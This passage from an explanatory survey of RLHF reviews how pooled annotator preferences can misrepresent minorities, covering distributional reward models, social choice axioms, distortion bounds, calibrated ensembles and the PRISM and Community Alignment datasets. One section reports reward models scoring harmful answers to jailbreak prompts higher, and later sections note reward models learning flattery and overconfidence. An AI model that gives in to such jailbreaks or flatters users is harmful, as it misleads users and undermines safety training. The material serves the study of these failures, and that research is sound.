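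The problem can be smaller when users choose inconsistently. If each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with these utilities, the 80% who prefer A sometimes choose B because they have little at stake, while the 20% who prefer B almost never choose A. A then wins only 58.5% of the choices, and its lead in learned reward shrinks to 0.34. How often users waver therefore gives some information about how much they care, but in this example not enough to put B ahead.

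Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more realistic case, a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Feedback from these users trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students miss information they need to pay for college.

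A pooled reward can favor one answer even when the majority and the average both favor another. In another of their examples, 60% of people value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average utility and beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. But B wins 90% of its comparisons with C, which raises its overall share of wins to 65%, against 60% for A, so the reward model scores B highest.

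They also show that the Borda count averages percentiles instead of utilities. Each person contributes the share of answers that they rank below the one being scored, counting ties as half. Someone who finds an answer slightly better than all the others adds as much to its score as someone who finds it vastly better.

### Incentives to misreport

Voters can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences under the Borda rule. In the colour example, blue's three supporters could claim to prefer green to red. Red would then win 4 comparisons, green 5 and blue 6, so blue would get the highest reward.

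Ordinary crowdworkers have little reason to try this, because they don't choose which pairs they see, don't know how others will vote, and may never use the final model. The incentive is stronger when a company trains on its users' feedback, since an organised group of users could care about the result and agree on how to vote. Such a group would also be harder to find if the pooled data didn't record who cast each vote.

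### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. The spread is meant to show how much the answer's value varies with the hidden context. It doesn't measure uncertainty from a lack of data, and it could remain even with unlimited comparisons.

In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of a normal distribution for each answer. The predicted probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

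$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1, $a$ wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. In the categorical version, the network assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. The chance that $a$ wins is the probability that a score drawn for $a$ exceeds one drawn for $b$, plus half the probability of a tie. Both versions apply the usual kind of loss to these probabilities.

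A model that gives each answer a distribution of scores can learn how wide that distribution should be even if only one annotator judges each pair. An uncontroversial answer of middling quality beats most poor answers and loses to most excellent ones. An answer that half the annotators love and half hate wins about half its comparisons against both poor and excellent answers, and a wide distribution fits that pattern better than a narrow one.

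The method can't distinguish between spread caused by different people, different criteria or careless choices. Its formula also treats the scores of two answers as independent, although someone who likes one blunt answer probably likes others too.

### A test on help, harm and jailbreaks

The researchers tested the method on the HH data, using reward models built from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Because the prompts revealed which criterion the original worker had used, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. This made the conflict stronger than in the original dataset. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the worker, it agreed with the worker 63% of the time.

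They measured hidden context with a version of explained variance, $r^2$, which is the variance of the mean scores across answers divided by that variance plus the average variance within each answer's score distribution. A value of 1 would mean that the text alone determines the score. For the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. The categorical version gave lower values (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), which also fell when the criteria were mixed. Neither version was given the criterion used to label each pair.

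The team then looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training, often by making helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. They took 187 pairs of answers by ChatGPT and Claude to such prompts, each with one safe and one harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also tested whether the reward models could pick the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

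| Reward model | Training labels | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

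The risk-averse versions rate an answer by the 1st percentile of its score distribution, which for a normal distribution is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. A harmful answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 gets −1.33, while a refusal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 gets −0.2. The harmful answer ranks lower despite its higher mean because the conflict between the two criteria widens its spread.

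All of the improvement came from risk aversion, since without it both new versions did worse than the standard model. The drop from 25.1% to 20.3% is a difference of only 9 pairs out of 187, so it could be due to chance. The drop to 13.4% is more convincing, at 22 pairs. The researchers only scored existing answers and didn't train a language model with the new rewards.

The model trained only on harmlessness labels still did far better on jailbreaks, at 3.7%. Developers who know which criterion each label refers to are therefore probably better off with separate scores, as in Safe RLHF. Distributional learning is more useful when nobody recorded the criterion, for example because annotators interpreted the same instructions differently. It handles differences in taste poorly, because a risk-averse score favours answers that hardly anyone dislikes over answers that some people love.

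### Unanimous preferences that a reward model reverses

Pooling annotators' choices resembles holding an election, so researchers have analyzed it with social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) examines how differences between elections and RLHF affect what voting theorems imply for RLHF. One important difference is that a reward model must score answers that nobody has judged, whereas voters rank every candidate.

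Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study this setting with rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features. This corresponds to training only the final layer of a reward model. They test two axioms. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer ranks higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some choice of weights gives a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the method produces that ranking. They prove that the Bradley–Terry loss can violate both axioms, as can a broad class of similar losses.

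Their counterexample is easier to follow if the two features are called detail and warmth. A majority values both equally, and a minority only wants less detail. There are three answers:

| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 1 |
| Answer B | 1 | 1 |
| Answer C | 0 | 0 |

The majority of annotators ranks three responses A, B, C and the minority ranks them C, B, A, so the vote shares are the same for every pair. A has one more unit of detail than B, and B has one more unit of both detail and warmth than C. B's extra warmth doesn't give it a larger margin over C than A has over B, so the best-fitting reward gives warmth a weight of zero.

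Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each answer, so close to the original that the fit hardly changes. If the copy of C has 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more warmth, everyone prefers it to C, the majority for its warmth and the minority for its brevity. But the reward gives positive weight to detail and almost none to warmth, so it scores the copy lower. This happens, again, because votes don't record strength of preference. The majority prefers B to C twice as strongly as A to B, and recording that difference would have shown that warmth matters.

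A reward model that could give every answer any score would not make this error, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda count. But more flexible models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that a model can still reverse unanimous preferences when its reward function is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and transformers, the networks behind language models.

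They treat written principles as the voters, so the failure means an answer can get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic. The result is therefore more relevant to a reward model that combines a few criteria than to one trained on the preferences of thousands of people, who will rarely be unanimous.

Ge and colleagues propose a different method that satisfies both axioms. It ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote, as far as the features allow, and never reverses a unanimous preference. But it needs data on the majority's choice for every pair of answers, which preference datasets rarely contain. Ge and colleagues also did not aim to outperform existing methods in practice. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual kind of loss and change the data. If comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the differences between answers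 are equally large, a weighted-sum reward respects unanimous preferences.

Majority consistency still fails under these conditions, but the researchers doubt that it is always desirable. If 51% of people want one style and 49% want another, the axiom requires the reward to follow the 51% completely, even though a compromise may be better. The reward would also have to switch completely if two in a hundred people changed their minds.

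### How much average utility pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much a bad ranking harms users, which the axioms don't. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of the average utility that was possible.

In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user follows an individual Bradley–Terry model. A number $b$ sets how reliably people choose what is better for them. If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

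$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

when there are many possible answers, however much data it has. If people pick the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, $b$ is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

Suppose 2.3% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from the special answer and 0.01 from any other. The first group nearly always votes for the special answer, while the rest choose almost at random, leaning slightly against it. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits the vote 50–50 and the special answer looks no better than the others, even though its average utility is 2.34 times as high. Strong preferences lose influence because the logistic curve flattens, so once a user is nearly certain to choose an answer, an even stronger preference adds hardly any votes.

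RLHF without a drift penalty guarantees only that distortion is at most the square of this limit, about 5.5 in this case. When drift is limited, the distortion can grow exponentially with $b$. Gölz and colleagues construct an example in which most comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model almost never gives. Of the two answers it does give, one is of some use to nearly everyone, and the other is useful only to a tiny group. Both usually lose to the popular answer, but the tiny group's votes can make its favourite lose slightly less often. The reward then ranks that answer above the more widely useful one, and tuning makes it the usual response.

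This example relies on the training comparisons being very different from what the starting model writes. Whether RLHF does much better when they match remains an open question in the paper. The matching case is closer to Anthropic's practice of collecting new comparisons from its latest models.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, 2.34 in the example, with or without a limit on drift. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head votes, rather than assigning scores. In the colour example, it would always choose blue.

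### Ensembles that match the vote shares

Another approach is to use several reward models that disagree as often as people do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the share of models that prefer one matches the share of annotators who do. If 70% of annotators prefer answer A, seven out of ten equally weighted models should score A higher. Developers could then tune a separate language model with each reward model and show users several answers, or let them pick the model they prefer.

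The method doesn't require knowing who voted. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models required depends on the acceptable error, not on the size of the population. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they build an approximate one. They train each new reward model on the part of the vote shares that the current set gets wrong, then adjust the weights of all the models.

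They trained sets of up to eight models on four datasets, three labelled by human annotators and one scored by AI models. Two to four models often matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single ranking could, and the improvement tapered off after about six. Beating a single ranking is fairly easy, though, because a ranking always predicts a 100–0 split, while an ordinary reward model can predict 70–30 by putting the scores 0.85 apart. The ensemble's main advantage therefore comes after the reward models are trained, because optimising a single reward turns a 70–30 preference into nearly the same answer for everyone.

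Matching vote shares also doesn't reveal how each person ranks the answers. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, while another population is split between A, B, C and C, B, A. Every pair of answers splits the vote evenly in both populations, but everyone's second choice is A in the first and B in the second. An ensemble calibrated to these vote shares could represent either population. It also treats individual inconsistency as disagreement between people, since its members would split 70–30 between A and B whether 30% of people firmly preferred B or everyone chose B 30% of the time.

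Another obstacle is that vote shares require several judgments per pair. The human-annotated datasets averaged between 3.5 and 7.6, whereas the HH data normally has one. Collecting more judgments per pair means covering fewer prompts for the same money.

### When pooling works well

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks answers by average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution, with some unusual distributions excepted, for every answer. This condition is plausible when annotators mostly make random errors, or when their tastes vary about as much for one answer as for another. It fails for the Pell Grant, which matters a great deal to some users and hardly at all to others.

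Even where the two differ, average utility isn't obviously the better goal. It gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous. If developers asked users to rate how much each answer mattered, users could also gain influence by exaggerating. A comparison limits this because each person can cast at most one vote for an answer, however strongly they claim to feel.

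Pooling does not always overrule majorities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a proof that RLHF respects majority preferences if a single evaluator labels each comparison, as is common in practice. This is only limited reassurance, because the evaluator may belong to the minority. The same paper also cites a result that, as the number of annotators grows, it becomes nearly certain that their preferences contain a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can agree with all three majorities, so any single reward model must contradict at least one of them, whatever scoring method is used.

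A system that knows something about its users can give them different answers. If half the users only want A and the other half only want B, any fixed policy satisfies half of them on average, while a policy that can tell the groups apart satisfies everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to users who belong to overlapping groups, and match the best possible distortion guarantee for every group at once. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The benefit depends on how much group membership reveals about people's preferences. If it reveals nothing, the worst-case guarantee is no better than for a single pooled policy.

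## PRISM and Community Alignment: datasets that record who chose

PRISM and Community Alignment link every choice to the annotator who made it, unlike the public release of Anthropic's data. PRISM includes a detailed profile of each person. Community Alignment has more choices per person, and it also uses a different method to generate the answers, because people can't express some preferences by choosing between ordinary model answers.

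### Profiles and conversations in PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, values and experience with language models. Each also wrote a "constitution", a few sentences on how an AI model should behave.

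The survey also asked people to rate the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings of 86 to 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They were much more divided about value alignment, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

Kirk and colleagues then asked each participant to hold six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were about something that reflected the participant's values, and two were about something controversial in their community. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave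 two answers at each later turn. The 1,396 participants had 8,011 conversations and rated 68,371 answers, about 49 each.

Unlike ordinary comparisons, these ratings show how far apart the person placed the answers. But a gap of 30 points may reflect a strong preference in one person and a mild one in another, so the ratings are more useful for modelling one person than for combining the preferences of many.

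In the survey, participants rated the qualities they wanted in a model in general. After each conversation, they rated the same qualities as reasons for their choice of model. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated, so people's general preferences were a poor guide to what they valued in a particular conversation. Kirk and colleagues think the topics, the models or the design of the task may partly explain the weak correlation.

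### Topics, rankings and welfare

Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether a person's background predicted which topics they raised. After they accounted for the type of conversation, 11% of the estimated effects were significant at a level where about 1% would be significant by chance alone. For example, older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people, and people in every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

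People from different backgrounds still asked many of the same questions. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Even when people asked the same question and got similar answers, their ratings differed, so differences in topic don't fully explain the disagreements in PRISM.

The team then ranked the 21 models by how often each one's answers beat the others'. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Zephyr, another small open model, did well on controversial topics but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of the regional shifts may be noise, because random samples of 100 participants couldn't clearly separate the top ten models.

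In a third analysis, the researchers simulated small groups choosing one model for everyone. They drew between 10 and 100 people, picked the model the group rated highest, and measured how well the wider population liked it. Larger groups tended to pick better models. Compared with representative groups, groups of 100 white Americans picked models that suited the US population slightly better on average but suited non-white people worse.

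People rated even the most popular model in the US sample highest only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others chosen at random, compared with 25% by chance. This doesn't mean that 55% of people consistently preferred a different model, because each choice depended on a few particular answers, and the same person could choose differently on another question.

### What PRISM leaves out

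PRISM's participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and 99% of the text is in English. The sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. The UK and US samples, each with a quota of at least 300 people, match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, although some skew remains.

PRISM instructed the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, so that length would influence ratings less. Most models exceeded the limit, but the average answer still had only 89 words, so the dataset is of little use for studying who prefers a long, thorough answer to a short one. Participants also wrote their own messages, so several people rarely judged the same set of answers.

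PRISM links ratings to people, so researchers could return to the same participants. Some took part again in 2025 for *PRISM-X* (2026), which tested personalised models on them.

A further limit is that the models' developers had already tuned them towards particular norms. Kirk and colleagues note that this prevents researchers from observing some preferences at all.

### Preferences that no answer expresses

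In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) made this limit the starting point for Community Alignment. They compare it to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, where neither choice reveals what the person wants.

The same can happen when a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model only writes secular answers, annotators can choose the kindest or the shortest, but they can't show whether they would have wanted a religious one.

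The Bradley–Terry model makes the problem precise. Let $f(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer draws on faith and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_u$ be how much user $u$ values this. Put everything else the user cares about into $g_u(x,y)$, so that $r_u = w_u f + g_u$. The probability that the user chooses answer $y_1$ over $y_2$ is then

$$\sigma\big(w_u[f(x,y_1)-f(x,y_2)] + g_u(x,y_1)-g_u(x,y_2)\big).$$

If neither answer draws on faith, the bracket is zero and $w_u$ disappears. Every value of $w_u$ then fits the choice equally well, so no number of such choices would help estimate it, even if the dataset recorded who made them. A reward model could still guess $w_u$ from other tastes that tend to go with it, but these choices couldn't be used to check the guess.

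The candidate answers therefore limit what anyone can learn from people's choices. How much this matters depends on how often models' answers differ in ways people care about.

### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

Zhang and colleagues looked at two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance.

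The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and chose one of four answers to each. About 70% of the requests concerned the two dimensions. For these requests, two answers leaned towards opposite ends of a dimension, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. Llama also wrote the first three, but researchers selected and labelled them by hand.

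To place people on each dimension, the team scored every choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores. These averages varied widely within each country but were distributed similarly across countries. For everyday requests, a user's country would therefore reveal little about where they stand on these dimensions.

The team then gave the same requests to 21 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini current in early 2025. A GPT-4o judge decided which side of the balanced answer each response fell on. On the hand-labelled answers, it was right 80 to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values.

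Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers match only 41% of human preferences. They took the lowest model score on each of two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The 41% is not the share of people who would be satisfied with the models' answers.

Many people in the survey seemed satisfied with the default Llama answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with 25% by chance. The main analysis excludes these choices because the default usually leaned towards self-expression or secular-rational values, which gave those values two of the four options. Including them moved people's scores towards self-expression, but many remained on the survival side, and scores on the traditional versus secular-rational dimension stayed balanced.

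Excluding the default also leaves few choices per person. About 14 of an American's 20 requests concerned the two dimensions, and at a 61% default rate only five or six of those choices would count. Random choices alone can then produce a wide spread. If someone makes three choices on each dimension, picking at random among the three remaining answers, the chance of scoring at least 0.5 on both dimensions is $(17/27)^2$, or about 40%. That is close to the reported 41% match if the lowest model scores are near the middle. People probably didn't choose at random, but neither the spread nor the match can rule it out. The models' scores vary less partly because each is an average over all the requests.

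The stronger evidence comes from a test that doesn't depend on the human scores. The team sampled four answers to the same request from one model and checked whether at least one leaned towards a given value. Averaged across models, only 15% of these sets contained a traditional answer and 30% a survival-oriented one. Annotators can't choose a traditional or survival-oriented answer when the set they see doesn't contain one.

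### How similar are different models' answers?

Drawing the four answers from different models may add little variety, because different models often give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models on 100 open-ended requests. It converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river.

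Some of that similarity is expected, because answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore weak evidence that their answers express the same idea.

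Some of the effect remained after this check. Between 20 and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with two to three times that share in the original study. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80% of their 750 metaphors about time mentioned a river, although there were many rarer comparisons. Neither team measured how similar people's own answers would be, so it is unclear whether models' answers are less varied than those of a group of human writers.

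### Asking for four answers at once

Most preference datasets sample each answer independently, so the model may give its most likely answer four times. Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model for all four answers in a single request, with the prompt "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model can then make each answer different from those it has already written. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely in the same set.

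With this method, the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%, even though the request didn't mention either dimension. The models evidently could write such answers but rarely did by default.

Independent sampling would need about 23 answers to reach the same 60% coverage. If each answer has a probability $p$ of being traditional, a set of $n$ answers contains at least one traditional answer with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, so 15% coverage with four answers implies that $p$ is about 4%. It would take even more answers if traditional ones were common for some requests and almost absent for others.

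The sets also varied in ways that have little to do with the two dimensions. When a user wrote that they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, four independent answers from GPT-4o all began "Of course!" In the set written together, one answer encouraged a break, another suggested five minutes of work, and a third said life isn't all about productivity. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that prompting reliably increased the variety of models' answers.

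### Four tuning methods on three sets of answers

Zhang and colleagues built three datasets from PRISM's opening messages to test whether more varied answers make preferences easier to learn. The first used four independent answers from Llama 3.3. The second used PRISM's original answers from its 21 models. The third used four answers that Llama 3.3 wrote together.

GPT-4o replaced PRISM's participants as the judge and chose the answer in each set that best expressed one of the four values. The researchers tried four methods of tuning two Llama models towards each value: showing the model ten examples of chosen answers, fine-tuning it on chosen answers, DPO, and a form of reinforcement learning that rewards an answer for being better than others to the same prompt. GPT-4o then compared each tuned model's answers with the original's.

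With DPO, the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, beat its original version this often:

| Value to learn | Independent answers, one model | PRISM's answers, 21 models | Diverse answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

A win rate of 50% means that tuning didn't move the model towards the intended value. Ordinary answers usually gave win rates only a little above this, even when they came from 21 models. The diverse answers gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was the smaller model when it was shown examples of survival values, where all three datasets gave win rates below 50%.

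Zhang and colleagues conclude that the standard methods fail on ordinary answers, which is a little too strong, because some of the win rates were well above 60%. The reinforcement learning results are also harder to interpret. The researchers often used a heavier drift penalty with the ordinary answers than with the diverse ones, to stop models from collapsing into refusals, and that penalty would itself have kept those models closer to their starting point. The DPO runs in the table all used the same penalty, so it can't explain the differences between them.

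On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, the judge was right 86% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival one. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, which makes sense for an experiment that tests whether a model can learn one fixed set of preferences from different sets of answers. The experiment doesn't test whether a model can learn a real person's preferences, which are less consistent and involve much more than these two dimensions. PRISM's answers may vary enough for a model to learn other tastes from them. Its participants rated answers higher when they were longer or ended with a question, and rated refusals much lower.

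### The Community Alignment data

Zhang and colleagues then collected real people's choices between more varied answers. An earlier workshop version of the dataset had almost 200,000 comparisons. The team added a second round in autumn 2025, mainly to include groups that the first had missed. The table compares the final dataset with PRISM and the Anthropic data:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
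|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Identifies who chose | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

One comparison in PRISM or Community Alignment can involve up to four answers, so a median annotator's 67 choices in Community Alignment give about 200 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. This is many more than in PRISM, but only about a tenth of the 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models needed to do better than chance. A reward model for one annotator would still have to learn a great deal from other people's choices.

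Annotators came from the same five countries as the survey. They answered some prompts from the researchers and wrote others themselves, then continued each conversation for two to four turns. The median annotator completed 26 conversations. The researchers instructed them to rely only on their own opinions and ignore what the company or other people might value.

The prompts with at least ten annotators let researchers estimate how opinion divides over the same answers, which most preference datasets don't allow. The estimates are still rough. If five of ten people choose an answer, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points. For 44% of comparisons, annotators also explained their choice in writing. One preferred an answer about a child's development because it gave measured advice and recognised that children develop at their own pace.

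The team checked whether annotators were paying attention, partly with test questions in which only one of the four answers had anything to do with the request. Staff also reviewed the written explanations, and the team removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed its checks. The checks didn't require annotators to agree with anyone, so unlike OpenAI's screening, they mainly exclude people who aren't reading rather than people with unusual tastes.

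Recruiting a representative group was difficult. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software, and 69% of the Indian annotators were men. The team selected a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches each country's target figures for age, gender and ethnicity, but it couldn't match the targets for education. Annotators also had to know some English, because the instructions were in English even for those who judged answers in Hindi or Portuguese.

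Llama 3.3 wrote all the answers, so the choices can only reveal preferences about differences that appeared in its answers when it was asked for diverse values. For the first turn, it wrote three answers together, and the fourth was its default answer. Asking for diverse values may not produce variety in humour or length, or views that the model doesn't associate with the word "values". *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) starts from people's views instead and turns survey answers from 92 countries into synthetic preference data, although nobody in the survey chose between the resulting texts.

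The way researchers collect choices may also affect how much a reward model learns to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared the share of pairs in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user with the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less. The first share was larger by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a public website where users vote on models' answers), and only 1.5 in Community Alignment.

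Part of this contrast arises because the two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of Community Alignment's pairs, compared with 40% of HH-RLHF's. Without those ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 52% of the time in Community Alignment and 59% in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Community Alignment, suggest that this smaller difference reflects who the annotators were and the instructions they received. But the answers came from different models and the conversations covered different subjects, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference came from the annotators.

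## What annotators' choices contain, and how stable they are

The method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) finds ways in which the two answers in a pair tend to differ, describes each difference in words, and tests whether it predicts which answer people choose. Researchers therefore don't have to think of a quality, such as flattery, in advance to find out whether annotators reward it.

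### From pairs of answers to named features

An embedding model first converts each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting answer B's list from answer A's captures how the two differ, but a person can't interpret the individual numbers. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs the list of differences from a few features. It has 32 features for a whole dataset, and only about four are active for a typical pair, so the features have to represent differences that recur in many pairs. A positive value means answer A has more of the quality a feature represents, and a negative value means answer B does.

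A language model then reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". To check the description, a second model reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer in each pair fits it better. The researchers keep the feature only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values.

So far the method hasn't used anyone's choices. The named features show a dataset's *measurable preferences*, meaning the differences on which its pairs could reveal a preference at all. *Expressed preferences* are the features that predict what people chose. To find them, the researchers fit a separate regression for each feature $z$:

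$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count. People often prefer longer answers, and longer answers tend to have more headings, so without $\ell$ some of the effect of length would show up as an effect of headings.

Each result is a change in win rate, which is the predicted chance that A wins when A has more of the quality, minus the chance that A wins when B has more of it. The researchers assigned answers to A and B at random, so a change of −14 points means that answers with more of the quality win roughly 43% of the time, not 36%.

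These effects are correlations, and an answer with many headings may also be better in ways that none of the features describe. But the features capture much of what can be predicted about annotators' choices. Movva and colleagues measure this by AUC, which here is the chance that a model gives A a higher probability of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that B won. Guessing scores 0.5, the features averaged 0.67, and a reward model with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.77. In Community Alignment, where some annotators explained their choices, at least one of a pair's four active features matched the explanation 60% of the time. Four inactive features picked at random matched 33% of the time, so luck could explain many of those matches.

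### What different datasets reward

The team applied the method to HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena, PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of Reddit comments ranked by votes, and the preference data for the open Tulu 3 models. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions.

Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received similar instructions, but the preferences that can be measured in the two datasets differ. The paired answers in PRISM differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a sensitive question. Those in Community Alignment differ more in content, such as practical steps or advice about mindset. Movva and colleagues attribute this to how the answers were generated. PRISM's came independently from 21 models, while Community Alignment's came from one model that was asked for diverse values.

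The table gives some of the expressed preferences. The last column converts each change into an approximate win rate at equal length.

| Dataset | Quality of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Approximate win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 43% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 43% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 43% |
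| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 | 46% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 35% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 60% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 33% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 55% |

The result for uncertainty in HH-RLHF fits the earlier finding that Anthropic's reward model scored fluent falsehoods above an admission of ignorance. The preference against uncertainty is probably stronger than −14 in the helpfulness half, because deflecting a request is often the less harmful choice in the red-teaming half. It is reasonable to prefer an answer to an expression of uncertainty when the model can answer correctly, but a reward model can learn from the same choices that uncertainty is always bad. Movva and colleagues point to earlier evidence that training on this data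 makes models overconfident.

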